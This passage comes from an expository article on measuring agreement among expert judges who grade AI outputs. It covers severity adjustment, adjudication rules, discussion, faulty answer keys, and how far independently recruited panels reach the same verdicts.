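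A bigger problem is that they fitted the model separately for each source of summaries. Each fit has its own zero point, and they describe no step that puts the 19 fits on a common scale, so a quality of 1 for T5 may not equal a quality of 1 for another model. They tried a joint model with a term for the source but couldn't estimate it. That term may be unnecessary, because each summary's quality already includes its source's contribution. They could fit one model to all the summaries and then average the estimates for each source.

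Even a sound joint model would need to be checked against something other than its own assumptions. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar corrections for automated judges and notes that removing known biases is necessary but not sufficient, and that the corrected score still needs validation. Here, new judges could compare summaries of the same article by T5 and by one of the models trained with a reward model. A judge's severity cancels out in such a comparison. If the judges usually preferred T5's summaries, the raw ranking of these two models would be right, and if they usually preferred the other model's, the adjusted ranking would be. Researchers could also hide some of the existing scores and test whether the joint model predicts them better with the judges' severities than without. Better predictions would show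 that the severities are real, but not that the highest-ranked summaries are the most useful to readers.

### When severity changes

The basic model gives each judge a single severity for the whole project, although judges drift. When a judge changes after retraining, the Council of Europe guide suggests treating the person as two judges, one before and one after.

To capture more gradual changes, a model needs to estimate a judge's severity in each period. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, points out that earlier models treated these severities as independent. In Uto's model, each period's severity depends on the one before, so the estimate for a period with few scores can draw on the periods around it.

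In *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) also allow a score to depend on the output the judge graded just before. For example, a physician may mark down an average reply after reading an excellent one. The judge's ability to tell good outputs from bad can also change gradually over the sequence in their model, as it might with practice or fatigue. A panel can use this model only if the organisers record the order in which each judge graded the outputs.

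These models still need each new batch to include some old replies. Otherwise, two periods of grading are as disconnected as the two groups of judges above.

A judge's severity can also vary along the scale. Someone may be average overall but reluctant to award the score that counts as a pass. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings* (2026) found that such differences affected pass–fail decisions in simulations and real data. Adjusting for overall severity would not correct for these differences.

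### What the adjustment can't fix

The model assumes that every score reflects one underlying quality, and that judges differ only in how much of it they require. Niu, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, tested this on safety ratings. For each of 100 conversations with a chatbot, five people had answered "no", "unsure" or "yes" to six questions, such as whether the conversation contained harmful content, bias or misinformation.

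The judges' severities ranged over 2.49 logits, which means the odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores were about 12 times greater for the judge who saw the most harm than for the one who saw the least. A higher score meant more harm, so the most "severe" judge in the model was the one least worried about the chatbot. Each judge was nevertheless consistent, with an *infit* between 0.89 and 1.16, where 1 is ideal. Infit compares the size of a judge's deviations from the model's predictions with the size expected by chance.

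The six questions didn't measure a single kind of safety. One common factor fitted the answers poorly, and the ICC ranged from 0.03 on breaches of policy to 0.62 on political affiliation. These results are a good reason to analyse the questions separately. Niu and colleagues also cite a slightly negative average correlation between the questions after the model had removed what they shared, but this is weak evidence because a value near −0.2 is normal for six questions even when they all measure the same thing. Sachdeva and Boudol recommend treating poor fit as information about the judges or the concept, rather than making the model more flexible to remove it.

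Pattern disagreement also remains after the adjustment. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 news summaries on a five-point scale. After the model accounted for severity, criteria and thresholds, individual scores still typically differed from its predictions by 0.9 points. That difference includes both random error and disagreement about particular summaries. The adjustment can't improve agreement much where severity is a small part of the variance, as it was for HealthBench's physicians.

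A more detailed model by Mignemi and colleagues can describe some of this disagreement. It has a separate severity for each judge on each criterion, which would suit psychiatrist C, who was strict about disclaimers and lenient about harm. It also has a term for each judge's bias for or against a particular output, which shows up when the judge scores that output unusually high or low on several criteria. But Mignemi and colleagues assume that these biases average to zero. If one physician notices a dangerous sentence and two overlook it, the model will tend to attribute the low scores to the first physician's bias.

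The same thing can happen with overall severity. The Council of Europe guide notes that the strictest judge may be the most senior, who notices small flaws that others miss. If psychiatrist C is right that every chatbot should disclose that it is an AI, C's low scores are accurate, and the adjustment moves them towards a standard that is too lenient. The model cannot detect this, because it measures severity only relative to the rest of the panel.

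An adjusted score therefore still depends on who is on the panel. In the pass/fail example, the output of quality 0.5 would pass 62% of the time with an average judge when the panel has one lenient and one strict member. With three lenient members and one strict, the average severity is half a logit lower. Setting that average to 0 raises the output's estimated quality to 1.0 and its pass rate with an average judge to 73%, although neither the output nor any judge's standard has changed. If the whole panel is too strict or too lenient, the organisers need outputs with trusted scores from outside the panel to correct the scores.

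Before adjusting a strict judge's scores, the organisers can ask the judge to explain a sample of them and show the explanations to the other judges. If the others then lower their own scores, the strict judge had probably found real faults, and the others' scores need correcting.

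## What should happen when judges disagree?

Judges can still disagree about a reply after their scores are adjusted for severity. If one physician gives the reply to the woman with the tight chest a 4 and another gives it a 2, the organisers still need a final score. *Adjudication* is a procedure for turning conflicting scores for an output into one, and the choice of procedure can decide whether the output passes.

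### Five rules and one reply

Suppose the pass mark is 3.5. A third physician, if the organisers called one in, would give the reply a 4. So would a senior physician reading it alone. But if the first two physicians discussed it, the one who gave it a 2 would point out that the reply recommends urgent care only "if the pain spreads". The other had missed that condition, and they would settle on a 2.

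| Rule | Calculation | Final score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the two scores | (4 + 2) / 2 | 3.0 | Fail |
| Add a third judge and average all three | (4 + 2 + 4) / 3 | 3.3 | Fail |
| Add a third judge and keep the two closest scores | (4 + 4) / 2 | 4.0 | Pass |
| Let a senior judge decide | 4 | 4.0 | Pass |
| Discuss until the judges agree | 2 | 2.0 | Fail |

A rule that looks precise can still leave gaps. If the third physician had given a 3, it would have been equally close to both original scores. Averaging it with the higher score gives 3.5, a pass, while averaging it with the lower gives 2.5, a fail.

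Medical researchers use several of these rules. In *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy in patients with diabetes*, an Egyptian study of eye disease, three people graded each photograph, and a consultant with at least 14 years' experience decided any case they disagreed on. *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography*, which compared cameras, used two graders. If they disagreed, it added a third and took the median grade.

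Organisers also have to decide which disagreements to resolve. Testing programmes often act only when two scores are more than a point apart. That makes sense when many scores are combined into a total. But if the result is a pass or a fail, any two scores on opposite sides of the pass mark should be reviewed, such as a 3 and a 4 when the pass mark is 3.5.

### Why the rule affects reliability

Johnson, Penny and Gordon (2000), in *The relation between score resolution methods and interrater reliability*, compared four common rules that American testing agencies had reported using to resolve disagreements between raters. They found that reliability depended on the rule, that some rules may inflate it, and that the choice of rule can change the percentage of papers that pass.

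A simple model shows how the inflation can happen. Imagine that three judges' errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. Let M be the average of their scores and *f* the score furthest from the other two. The average of the two closest scores is then

(3M − f) / 2 = M + (M − f) / 2

The error in M has a variance of 1/3. Discarding *f* adds a quarter of the average squared distance between *f* and M, and that average is 1.22 for three normal errors. The total variance is 0.33 + 1.22/4 = 0.64, so the typical error is √0.64 = 0.80. The last column below assumes that real differences between outputs are as large as one judge's errors.

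| Final score | Typical error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Average of two judges | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Average of the two closest of three | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Median of three | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Average of three | 0.58 | 0.75 |

Keeping the two closest scores is worse than never calling the third judge. It also makes the panel's agreement look excellent, because the rule selects scores for being similar. The kept scores would have an ICC of about 0.90, although the ICC for any two judges chosen in advance is 0.50.

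Discarding an outlying score makes more sense when judges occasionally make gross mistakes, such as entering a 1 for a 5, than when the score comes from a judge with a different standard or from the only judge who noticed a dangerous sentence. A senior judge's decision is still one judge's score. The senior judge's typical error has to be about 30% smaller than an ordinary judge's for that score to be as accurate as the average of two ordinary judges' scores.

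Adjudication can also treat similar outputs differently. Measurement Inc.'s *The Quest for Consistency* gives the example of two students, Casey and Leila, whose answers are about equally good. Casey's is among the 20% that two judges score. They give it a 0 and a 1, so a supervisor reviews it and makes the final score 1. If only one judge scores Leila's answer and gives it a 0, the 0 stands because there is no disagreement to review. A developer comparing two chatbots should therefore have two judges grade the same share of each chatbot's replies, chosen at random.

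### What discussion changes

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared majority vote with discussion. Three retina specialists graded photographs on a five-point scale for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. They first worked alone, then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until all three accepted one grade.

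| Grade after discussion | Photographs | Majority vote gave the same grade | Vote was lower | Vote was higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retinopathy | 1,478 | 1,469 | 0 | 9 |
| Mild | 125 | 62 | 58 | 5 |
| Moderate | 144 | 118 | 25 | 1 |
| Severe | 50 | 36 | 13 | 1 |
| Proliferative (most advanced) | 16 | 15 | 1 | 0 |

Discussion among the specialists changed 113 of the 1,813 majority-vote grades, 97 of them to a more serious grade. The majority vote had missed 25 of the 210 cases that the specialists graded moderate or worse after discussion. Weighted kappa between the votes and the final grades was 0.91 despite these misses, because most of the photographs showed healthy eyes.

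The changes were mostly in one direction, probably because small lesions are easy to overlook. A specialist who sees one can point it out to the others, but in a majority vote the two who missed it prevail. Krause and colleagues found 193 differences between the final grades and the majority votes of three general ophthalmologists. In 69 of these, the ophthalmologists had missed or undercounted microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) or, occasionally, overcounted them. Another 39 involved artefacts, such as dust on the lens, that can look like disease.

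Measuring the votes against the specialists' final grades is circular, since the specialists could have talked each other into mistakes. But some indirect evidence suggests that the final grades were better. Krause and colleagues trained a model to detect retinopathy and gave it sharper images, which make tiny lesions easier to see. Its score for detecting mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 (1 is perfect) when measured against the final grades, but hardly improved when measured against the majority votes. The difference would make sense if the votes had missed tiny lesions, although the researchers had also tuned the model on grades from the same kind of discussion.

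The specialists also found that they drew the boundaries between grades differently, and they resolved many disagreements by agreeing on more precise definitions. Some had been using a broader definition of macular oedema, a related condition, than the study's. During the discussions they settled on the study's definition and reassessed every photograph that might show the condition.

### Which disagreements survive discussion

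Discussion doesn't always lead to agreement. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) had 36 sleep technologists work in panels of three to classify recordings of brain activity and other signals. The technologists assigned each 30-second segment to one of five stages, such as wakefulness or REM sleep.

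The technologists then took turns reviewing their disagreements, one round each. Each saw the others' classifications and reasons under pseudonyms. To submit a classification, a technologist had to cite at least one rule from the official guidelines and state how far the recording met its conditions.

All three judges initially agreed on 56% of the 10,349 segments. After three rounds they agreed on 84%, but 1,667 of the 4,543 disagreements remained. The final classifications lowered the share of sleep counted as REM, a figure doctors use in diagnosis. There was no independent answer to check against, so the study can't show how many of the resolved cases were correct.

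The strongest predictor of a lasting disagreement was technologists citing different features of the recording as their reasons. Disagreements involving slow brain waves were especially persistent, while those involving a major body movement were usually resolved. Part of this pattern is expected, because people who still disagree will tend to cite different rules, but organisers can still use it to decide which guidelines to examine first.

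Panels with different levels of experience also left more disagreements unresolved. The thousands of segments make this evidence look stronger than it is, because experience varied only between panels and there were only 12 panels.

The researchers chose pseudonyms after watching three technologists discuss cases in person. Some of the discussion favoured the people who were most dominant or seemed most expert, and the same seemed to happen on a video call. A physician might abandon a correct grade of 2 because a famous cardiologist gave a 4. Pseudonyms hide a judge's rank but not their confidence or skill in arguing.

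Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, further reduced the pressure to agree in a study of online workers who classified texts. After discussing a case, each worker chose an answer privately and could mark the case "irresolvable". Workers with few disagreements to discuss got other tasks to fill the time. Without these tasks, workers could have avoided work by guessing the majority's answer. Busy specialists face the same temptation when their disagreements lead to meetings.

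### A standing procedure for disputes

Every year, mathematical olympiads resolve disputes about proofs under rules that everyone knows in advance. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), contestants receive a whole number of points from 0 to 7 for each problem. Before the contest, a jury of national team leaders approves the marking schemes.

Each team's leader and deputy assess their own contestants' solutions, while *coordinators* appointed by the host assess them independently. The two sides then meet to agree on the scores and sign a form. If they can't agree, the dispute goes up a ladder:

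1. The captain for that problem tries to settle it.
2. The chief coordinator tries next.
3. The jury decides, after hearing the chief coordinator's recommendation.

Leaders have an interest in high scores for their own team, but they also have a reason to study an unusual proof closely, which a tired coordinator might not do. The coordinators see many countries' solutions to the same problem, so they can check that similar proofs get similar scores. The leader and deputy of the country that proposed the problem take over the coordinators' role for the host country's contestants, so that the host doesn't mark its own team.

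The European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) has a similar series of steps for resolving disagreements, ending with an appeal committee. A committee member who submits an appeal acts only as a team leader in that case.

An AI evaluation could likewise appoint someone to argue for an output. This person would look for a valid argument that the judges had missed, but would not vote on the score. The procedure suits proofs because a mathematician can point to the step that fails. But if two psychiatrists disagree about whether a chatbot must disclose that it is an AI, escalating the dispute only changes whose values decide it.

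### Errors that agreement hides

A panel that reviews only its disagreements will never find the errors its judges share. In Krause and colleagues' study, for example, a lesion that all three specialists missed would also be missing from the final grades.

The problem is worse when the AI system under test helps decide which cases people review. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared an algorithm with human graders in a national screening programme. When the algorithm and the human agreed on an image that hadn't gone to adjudication, their shared grade became the reference. The algorithm was therefore counted as correct on all those images, even if both had made the same mistake.

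Testing organisations have checked whether disagreement rules miss unusual scores. *When raters disagree, then what* (2002) statistically analysed scores from the Test of Spoken English, which used a third judge to resolve discrepancies, to see whether this rule had caught every anomaly. A simpler check for an AI panel is to send a random sample of agreed outputs to a new judge. If the new judge finds no errors in 100 such outputs, the error rate among agreed outputs is below about 3% with 95% confidence, provided the new judge doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the panel.

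Discussion also makes judges' later scores unsuitable for measuring inter-rater reliability. The sleep technologists' 84% agreement shows how often discussion led to a shared answer, not how often three new technologists would agree. A report should give the agreement before discussion and label any later figure as agreement after discussion. The organisers also can't use the Spearman–Brown formula on the later scores, because the judges have influenced each other.

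### When the output is right and the answer key is wrong

Experts can also agree with an answer key that is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished physics problems from specialists. A world expert could solve most of them in about a day or less. Each problem had a definite answer, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right.

Astra's score was initially lower. Chandra and colleagues rechecked several answers they had marked wrong, consulted the specialists who wrote the problems, and found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the specialists corrected these, Astra's answer was right in each case. Chandra and colleagues also found two problems that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so they widened the answer key to accept the conventions they had seen in the models' answers.

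The better a model gets, the more likely it is that a rejected answer is right. Let *p* be the share of problems that the model solves and *q* the share for which the key is right. If their errors are independent and they never make the same mistake, the share of rejected answers that are really right is

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

With a key that is right 90% of the time, the result depends heavily on the model.

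| Problems the model solves | Rejected answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9% |
| 80% | 29% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 98% | 83% |

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found this problem on a larger scale. Physicists reviewed 250 questions from four physics benchmarks for which the grading had rejected all of GPT-5.6-Sol's answers. They blamed a faulty question or answer key for 143 of the rejections and the automatic grading for 95. Only 12 were clearly the model's errors. The model could also have been wrong on some of the faulty questions, so its answers to the other 238 questions weren't necessarily all correct.

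The faults needed different repairs. In one case, the automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent form √6P/18. In another, from a fifth benchmark, the problem didn't specify which of two standard conventions to use, and the two conventions gave energies that differed by a factor of four, so an expert added the missing definition.

Reviewing only the rejected answers also creates a bias, because it can raise a model's score but won't find wrong answers that the key accepts. Suppose a key accepts 600 of 1,000 answers, and experts find that 200 of the other 400 are right. The score rises from 60% to 80%, but if 5% of the 600 accepted answers are wrong, the true score is 77%. Some of TheoPhysEval's specialists used AI tools to solve their own problems, so its key could share a model's mistake and accept the wrong answer.

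When an output contradicts the experts' answer key, reviewers should check the key without presuming that the output is right. Ideally, another specialist solves the problem without seeing either answer. For medical replies, the equivalent is to check the disputed claim against current guidance. If a chatbot recommends a dose that is wrong under the rubric, the guidance may have changed since someone wrote the rubric.

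### Sorting disagreements by cause

*EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) proposes a rule for companies that test AI systems. At least two experts grade each task and a third adjudicates. If agreement, measured by kappa, is below 0.6, the company revises the rubric and regrades before using the results. Revising the rubric helps when it is unclear, but it can hide a conflict of values.

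*Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a workflow that separates two of the causes. It measures ambiguity and disagreement for each item, then collects more context for ambiguous items and sends disputed ones to discussion, which produces new guidelines. A panel of specialists could combine this idea with the safeguards above:

1. The judges score alone and write a short reason for each score. The organisers save these scores and calculate inter-rater reliability from them.
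2. The organisers select outputs whose scores straddle the pass mark, outputs that contradict the answer key or rubric, and a random sample on which the judges agreed.
3. The judges read each other's reasons without names and score again privately. If a judge overlooked something, the judge corrects the score. If the key was wrong, the organisers correct it and regrade every output it affected.
4. If the judges still differ, they write down what they assumed about the user and how they read the criterion. Where these don't match, the organisers supply the missing fact or rewrite the criterion, and regrade every output it applies to.
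5. If the judges now share the same facts and reading but still differ, the organisers record the split and ask whoever is responsible for the AI system to make a policy decision.

Step 3 is for errors, such as the physician missing the condition attached to urgent care. Step 4 is for ambiguity, including uncertainty that more context would reduce, and step 5 is for conflicts of value.

A recorded split between judges can still give the developer a usable result, although how to train a model on it is a separate problem. Imagine that psychiatrists grade 200 replies. They all agree that 150 pass and 20 fail. The other 30 pass only if a chatbot doesn't have to disclose that it is an AI. The developer can report that 90% pass without a disclosure rule and 75% pass with one. If the developer then adopts the rule, 75% becomes the official result, and the record should show that the developer,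 not the psychiatrists, made that decision.

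## Would a second panel reach the same verdict?

In the example of the 200 replies, 75% pass once the developer requires a disclosure. That figure comes from one panel of psychiatrists. If the developer recruited a second panel of psychiatrists to grade the same replies, that panel might pass 60% or 85% of them. *Inter-panel reliability* is how closely independently recruited panels match in their scores or cut scores. The developer can't measure it with a single panel, however well that panel's members agree.

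### What the members of a panel share

Judges on the same panel usually have more in common than their expertise. The organisers may have found them through the same hospital. The same person trains them, answers their questions and chairs their discussions. If that trainer says that a reply without an emergency number can't get more than a 3, every judge on the panel will apply the rule, while another panel's trainer may never mention it.

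Influences like these move all of a panel's scores in the same direction. Let σ²_panel be the variance between the levels that different panels settle on, and σ²_judge the variance between judges within a panel. If *k* judges each grade the same large set of outputs, their average varies from one panel to another with variance

Var(panel average) = σ²_panel + σ²_judge / k

Adding judges to a panel reduces only the effect of differences among its judges on the panel's average score. Suppose that on a five-point scale, panels typically differ from the overall average by 0.3 points, and judges differ from their own panel's level by 0.6 points.

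| Judges | Panel term | Judge term | Typical error | Error estimated from the judges' spread alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One panel of 3 | 0.090 | 0.120 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| One panel of 12 | 0.090 | 0.030 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| One panel of 48 | 0.090 | 0.008 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Two panels of 6 | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Four panels of 3 | 0.023 | 0.030 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The result from one panel of 48 judges looks accurate to within about a tenth of a point, but the typical error is still 0.31 points. Twelve judges split into four separate panels give a more accurate result than 48 on one panel.

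This calculation uses *generalizability theory*, which Bloch and Norman (2012) describe in *Generalizability theory for the perplexed* as an extension of classical reliability theory that looks at the various sources of error in a measurement. Analysts estimate how much variance each source contributes, then predict how reliable other designs would be. But they can't estimate σ²_panel from one panel. If a trainer's remark lowers every judge's scores by 0.3, the differences between the judges stay the same, and so do the ICC and alpha.

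The panel term, σ²_panel, isn't always large. It is close to zero if the organisers draw judges at random from one big pool and each judge works alone from a written rubric. It grows with whatever a panel's members share with each other but not with the members of other panels.

### Pass marks from more than one panel

Exam boards occasionally have several panels set a pass mark for the same test, with conflicting results. The panels mostly use versions of the Angoff method, in which judges estimate how a borderline candidate would do on each question.

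The most reassuring evidence comes from teacher licensing in the United States. Tannenbaum and Kannan (2015), in *Consistency of Angoff-Based Standard-Setting Judgments*, compared two panels of 14 to 23 educators on each of nine tests and found very little difference between their pass marks. Tannenbaum (2011), in *Setting Standards on The Praxis Series™ Tests*, reports standard errors for 16 such tests, which averaged 1.29 points and never exceeded 2.14. Each standard error is half the difference between two panels' pass marks, so the marks were 2.6 points apart on average and 4.3 at most.

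In *An Examination of the Replicability of Angoff Standard Setting Results* (2014), Clauser, Margolis and Clauser compared three panels for each of six exercises. In four of the six, differences between panels made up a large part of the total error. They conclude that the variation within one panel is only a lower bound on the variation to expect from repeating the exercise.

The widest gap between panels was at a Malaysian dental school. Ho, Abu Kassim and colleagues (2025), in *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests*, divided 12 teachers into two panels of six, matched for experience, gender, ethnicity, specialism and rank. The panels' median pass marks for the same 20 multiple-choice questions were 49.75% and 66.12%, so a student would need 10 correct answers to pass under the first and 14 under the second.

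This disagreement wasn't visible in either panel's own data. The judges' individual pass marks had standard deviations of only 2.7 and 1.9 points, which suggests that the averages of two such panels should differ by about 1.4 points, but they differed by 16.5. The ICCs were also good, at 0.87 and 0.80, but here the ICC reflects whether a panel's judges agreed on which questions were hard or easy, and can't show whether the whole panel expected too much.

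| Method and questions | Panel A, average pass mark | Panel B, average pass mark | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angoff, multiple choice | 49.3 | 65.8 | 16.5 |
| Angoff, short answers | 52.0 | 56.7 | 4.7 |
| Ebel, multiple choice | 47.4 | 55.9 | 8.5 |
| Ebel, short answers | 48.3 | 47.8 | 0.4 |

The panels' pass marks were much closer on the short-answer questions, even though panel B's judges agreed less with one another under the Angoff method, where their ICC fell to 0.47. Ho and colleagues treat the short-answer pass marks as reproducible because the gaps between panels weren't statistically significant. That is weak evidence for the Angoff marks, because with six judges per panel and ten questions, a real difference of four or five points could easily go undetected.

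### Why some panels match and others don't

The American panels shared much more than a test and a method. The procedure that Tannenbaum describes is meant to change only the people on the panel. The first panel spends about two hours writing a description of what a minimally qualified teacher knows and can do, and the second panel receives that description and adds examples to it. The same researcher leads both panels and can tell the second what the first one meant.

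If the nine pairs in the 2015 study also worked this way, their results show that different teachers apply the same description in much the same way, but not that a second panel would have written the same description. In Malaysia, the panels had different moderators and held their final discussions in separate rooms. Ho and colleagues report only a phrase about safe practice and course outcomes as the definition of a borderline student, so judges could easily have imagined different students.

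The Ebel results fit this explanation. The Ebel method uses an expected success rate for each category of question, and Ho and colleagues report only one set of rates, which both panels apparently used. If so, the panels had one less thing to disagree about, which may be why the gap on multiple-choice questions was only half as large.

Showing panels the same exam results may also bring their pass marks closer together. Ho and colleagues report that four panels studied by Norcini and Shea gave consistent estimates for medical exams, and suggest that data on the questions' difficulty may have helped. *The Impact of Examinee Performance Information on Judges' Cut Scores* (2011) analysed 18 panels for medical licensing exams, and in every one the judges' pass marks moved closer together after they saw how candidates had done. But judges can follow such data too readily. In another experiment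 that Ho and colleagues cite, judges changed their estimates substantially even when the researchers had manipulated the figures, so two panels that see the same misleading data could agree on a wrong standard. Exam results can't explain the agreement on the 16 American tests, because the panels recommended those pass marks before anyone had taken the tests.

Experience may have contributed to the gap between the panels. All 12 Malaysian teachers were new to standard setting, and panel B's members had taught for a median of 21.5 years, compared with 14 for panel A. Larger panels would have reduced the 1.4 points of the gap expected from differences between judges, but not the other 15.

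### How many judges does a panel need?

Zieky and his colleagues warn that a panel of fewer than eight judges may be hard to defend, and other guides suggest 10 to 15. In *Insights into the Angoff method*, Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues (2016) simulated 4,900 panels, with 5 to 80 judges and tests of 5 to 80 questions, and measured how far each panel's cut score fell from the true one. They recommend about 15 judges for a test with at least 80 questions, and at least 20 judges for one with fewer than 15 questions.

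These recommendations depend on a simulation that assumes a true cut score exists and draws each judge's strictness and accuracy at random, independently of the other judges. In the second round, influential judges count for more, but no trainer or discussion can shift a whole panel. σ²_panel is therefore zero, and the errors average out as the panel grows. Even under these favourable conditions, the spread of scores within a panel explained only 5.1% of the variation in how close the panel came to the true cut score.

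The judge and panel terms in the formula are equal when *k* is σ²_judge / σ²_panel, which is 0.36 / 0.09 = 4 in the earlier example. With more than four judges, most of the remaining error comes from the panel, so starting a second panel is better than enlarging the first. However, very small panels have fewer people to notice an error during discussion.

### Two committees for the same papers

Scientific conferences have tested directly whether two panels reach the same verdict. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, later reanalysed the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe a larger version from 2021 in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). That time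 the reviewers didn't know that anyone else was reviewing the same paper.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by only one committee | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Kappa, from these counts | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

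Another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Many of the split decisions concerned borderline papers. If a near-accept and a near-reject count as the same verdict, the share of split decisions falls from 23% to 16%. The organisers also showed senior reviewers the other committee's reasoning. In 48% of the responses, the reviewers said that the paper could have gone either way. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% did they think the other committee was right.

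For 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous, so either one would have looked completely reliable on its own.

Committees also differed over which papers needed an ethics review. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Panels could disagree in the same way in safety evaluations, where their main job may be to spot a few dangerous outputs among hundreds of harmless ones.

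The 2021 experiment may slightly overstate the disagreement. Some authors put more effort into answering the reviewers who seemed more favourable, and for 50 papers they left comments only on the copy with the higher score.

### Agreement that stays inside a committee

The NeurIPS data also allow a rough estimate of how much of a committee's agreement another committee would share. Cortes and Lawrence split the variance of reviewers' scores into 1.28 for the quality that reviewers recognised in common, 0.24 for severity and 1.27 for individual opinion. After correcting for severity, they expected a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50, close to the observed 0.55. But 0.50 is the correlation between two single reviewers. Committees average at least three reviewers, which should cancel much of the individual opinion:

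1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75

The observed correlation, 0.55, is well below that. One explanation is that some of the "common" quality was shared only within a committee. To produce the observed correlation, the part that both committees recognised would have to be 0.55 × 1.70 = 0.94. The other 0.34, about a quarter of the 1.28, would be particular to each committee. Because the correlation is uncertain, that share could be anywhere from about 10% to 44%.

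These committees each had their own view of particular papers, whereas in Malaysia one panel was stricter about the test as a whole. The committees' disagreement is the equivalent of pattern disagreement between judges. It can even raise the ICC within a panel, because a view that all the members share looks like a real difference between outputs.

*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) found a similar shortfall. From the agreement between reviewers at another conference, ICLR, Huang predicted that two committees of four would disagree 21.9% of the time. At NeurIPS in 2021, the figure was 26.6%, excluding withdrawn papers. Huang points out that reviewers whose views converge during discussion look as if they had recognised the same quality, which could explain the shortfall. Randomness in the final decision could also be responsible, since adding some to the model raised the prediction to 25.7%.

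The shortfall is sometimes small. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) takes a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer from a meta-analysis and predicts correlations of 0.61 to 0.67 between panels of three or four. The NeurIPS figures are a little lower than this, but a repeated review of applications to the US National Science Foundation gave 0.60 to 0.66, close to the prediction.

Discussion can raise agreement within a panel more than agreement between panels. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports that at ICLR in 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after authors replied and reviewers talked. If the reviewers had converged on something that any committee would see, the correlation between committees of four should have risen from about 0.41 to 0.66, by the Spearman–Brown formula. At NeurIPS in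 2021, the correlation between committees went from 0.575 to 0.586. The comparison is loose because the conferences are different, but it suggests that most of the extra agreement stayed inside each committee.

Arbuzov and colleagues also simulated reviewers who changed their scores as the real ones had, but without learning anything new about the papers. Agreement still rose, from 0.15 to 0.26, while the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Authors' real replies do contain information, but the public scores can't show how much it helped.

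Experiments with grant applications have had similar results. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) compared panels reviewing medical research proposals and concluded that discussion did not improve reliability. Pier and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, had four panels score the same applications to the US National Institutes of Health. After discussion, agreement rose within each panel but fell between panels.

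Discussion probably improves agreement between panels more when someone can point to a fact that the others missed, as the retina specialists did with tiny lesions, than when a persuasive member cares a great deal about something like disclaimers. Another panel could find the same lesion but would have no way to learn of that member's concern.

### A second panel on a small budget

AI evaluations with two independent expert panels seem to be very rare. The three psychiatrists formed a single panel, and HealthBench and GDPval each report agreement within one pool of experts. METR's study of AI-written code came closest. Its maintainers reviewed human-written changes that the same projects had already merged, but under different conditions from the original reviews.

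A developer can measure inter-panel reliability without grading everything twice. Suppose 12 physicians are to grade 600 replies, with three physicians per reply. As one large group, each would grade 150. The developer could instead do the following:

1. Recruit four panels of three through different hospitals or professional bodies, and give each panel its own trainer.
2. Give all the panels the same rubric and the same written description of a borderline reply, and keep the panels apart until they finish.
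3. Have every panel grade the same 60 randomly chosen replies, mixed in with the rest. Divide the other 540 at random, so that each panel gets 135.
4. Save the scores from before and after any discussion.

Each physician now grades 195 replies, which is 30% more work. The developer also has to pay for four training sessions. In return, the 60 shared replies show how much the verdict depends on the panel.

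Suppose the panels' average scores on those replies are 3.4, 3.6, 3.9 and 4.1, which have a variance of 0.097. If the averages of judges on the same panel typically differ from their panel's level by 0.3, the judges account for 0.3² / 3 = 0.03 of this. The rest is the panel term:

σ²_panel = 0.097 − 0.030 = 0.067

Panels therefore differ by about 0.26 points (the square root of 0.067) for reasons that adding judges wouldn't remove. This estimate is rough because it comes from only four panels. Even if σ²_panel were zero, differences between judges would produce gaps this large about one time in twelve.

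Two panels would be cheaper but less informative. Two panels of 12, each with the typical error of 0.35 from the earlier table, will come within 0.2 points of each other by chance about a third of the time, so one close match is weak reassurance. But a gap like the one in Malaysia is informative even in a single comparison.

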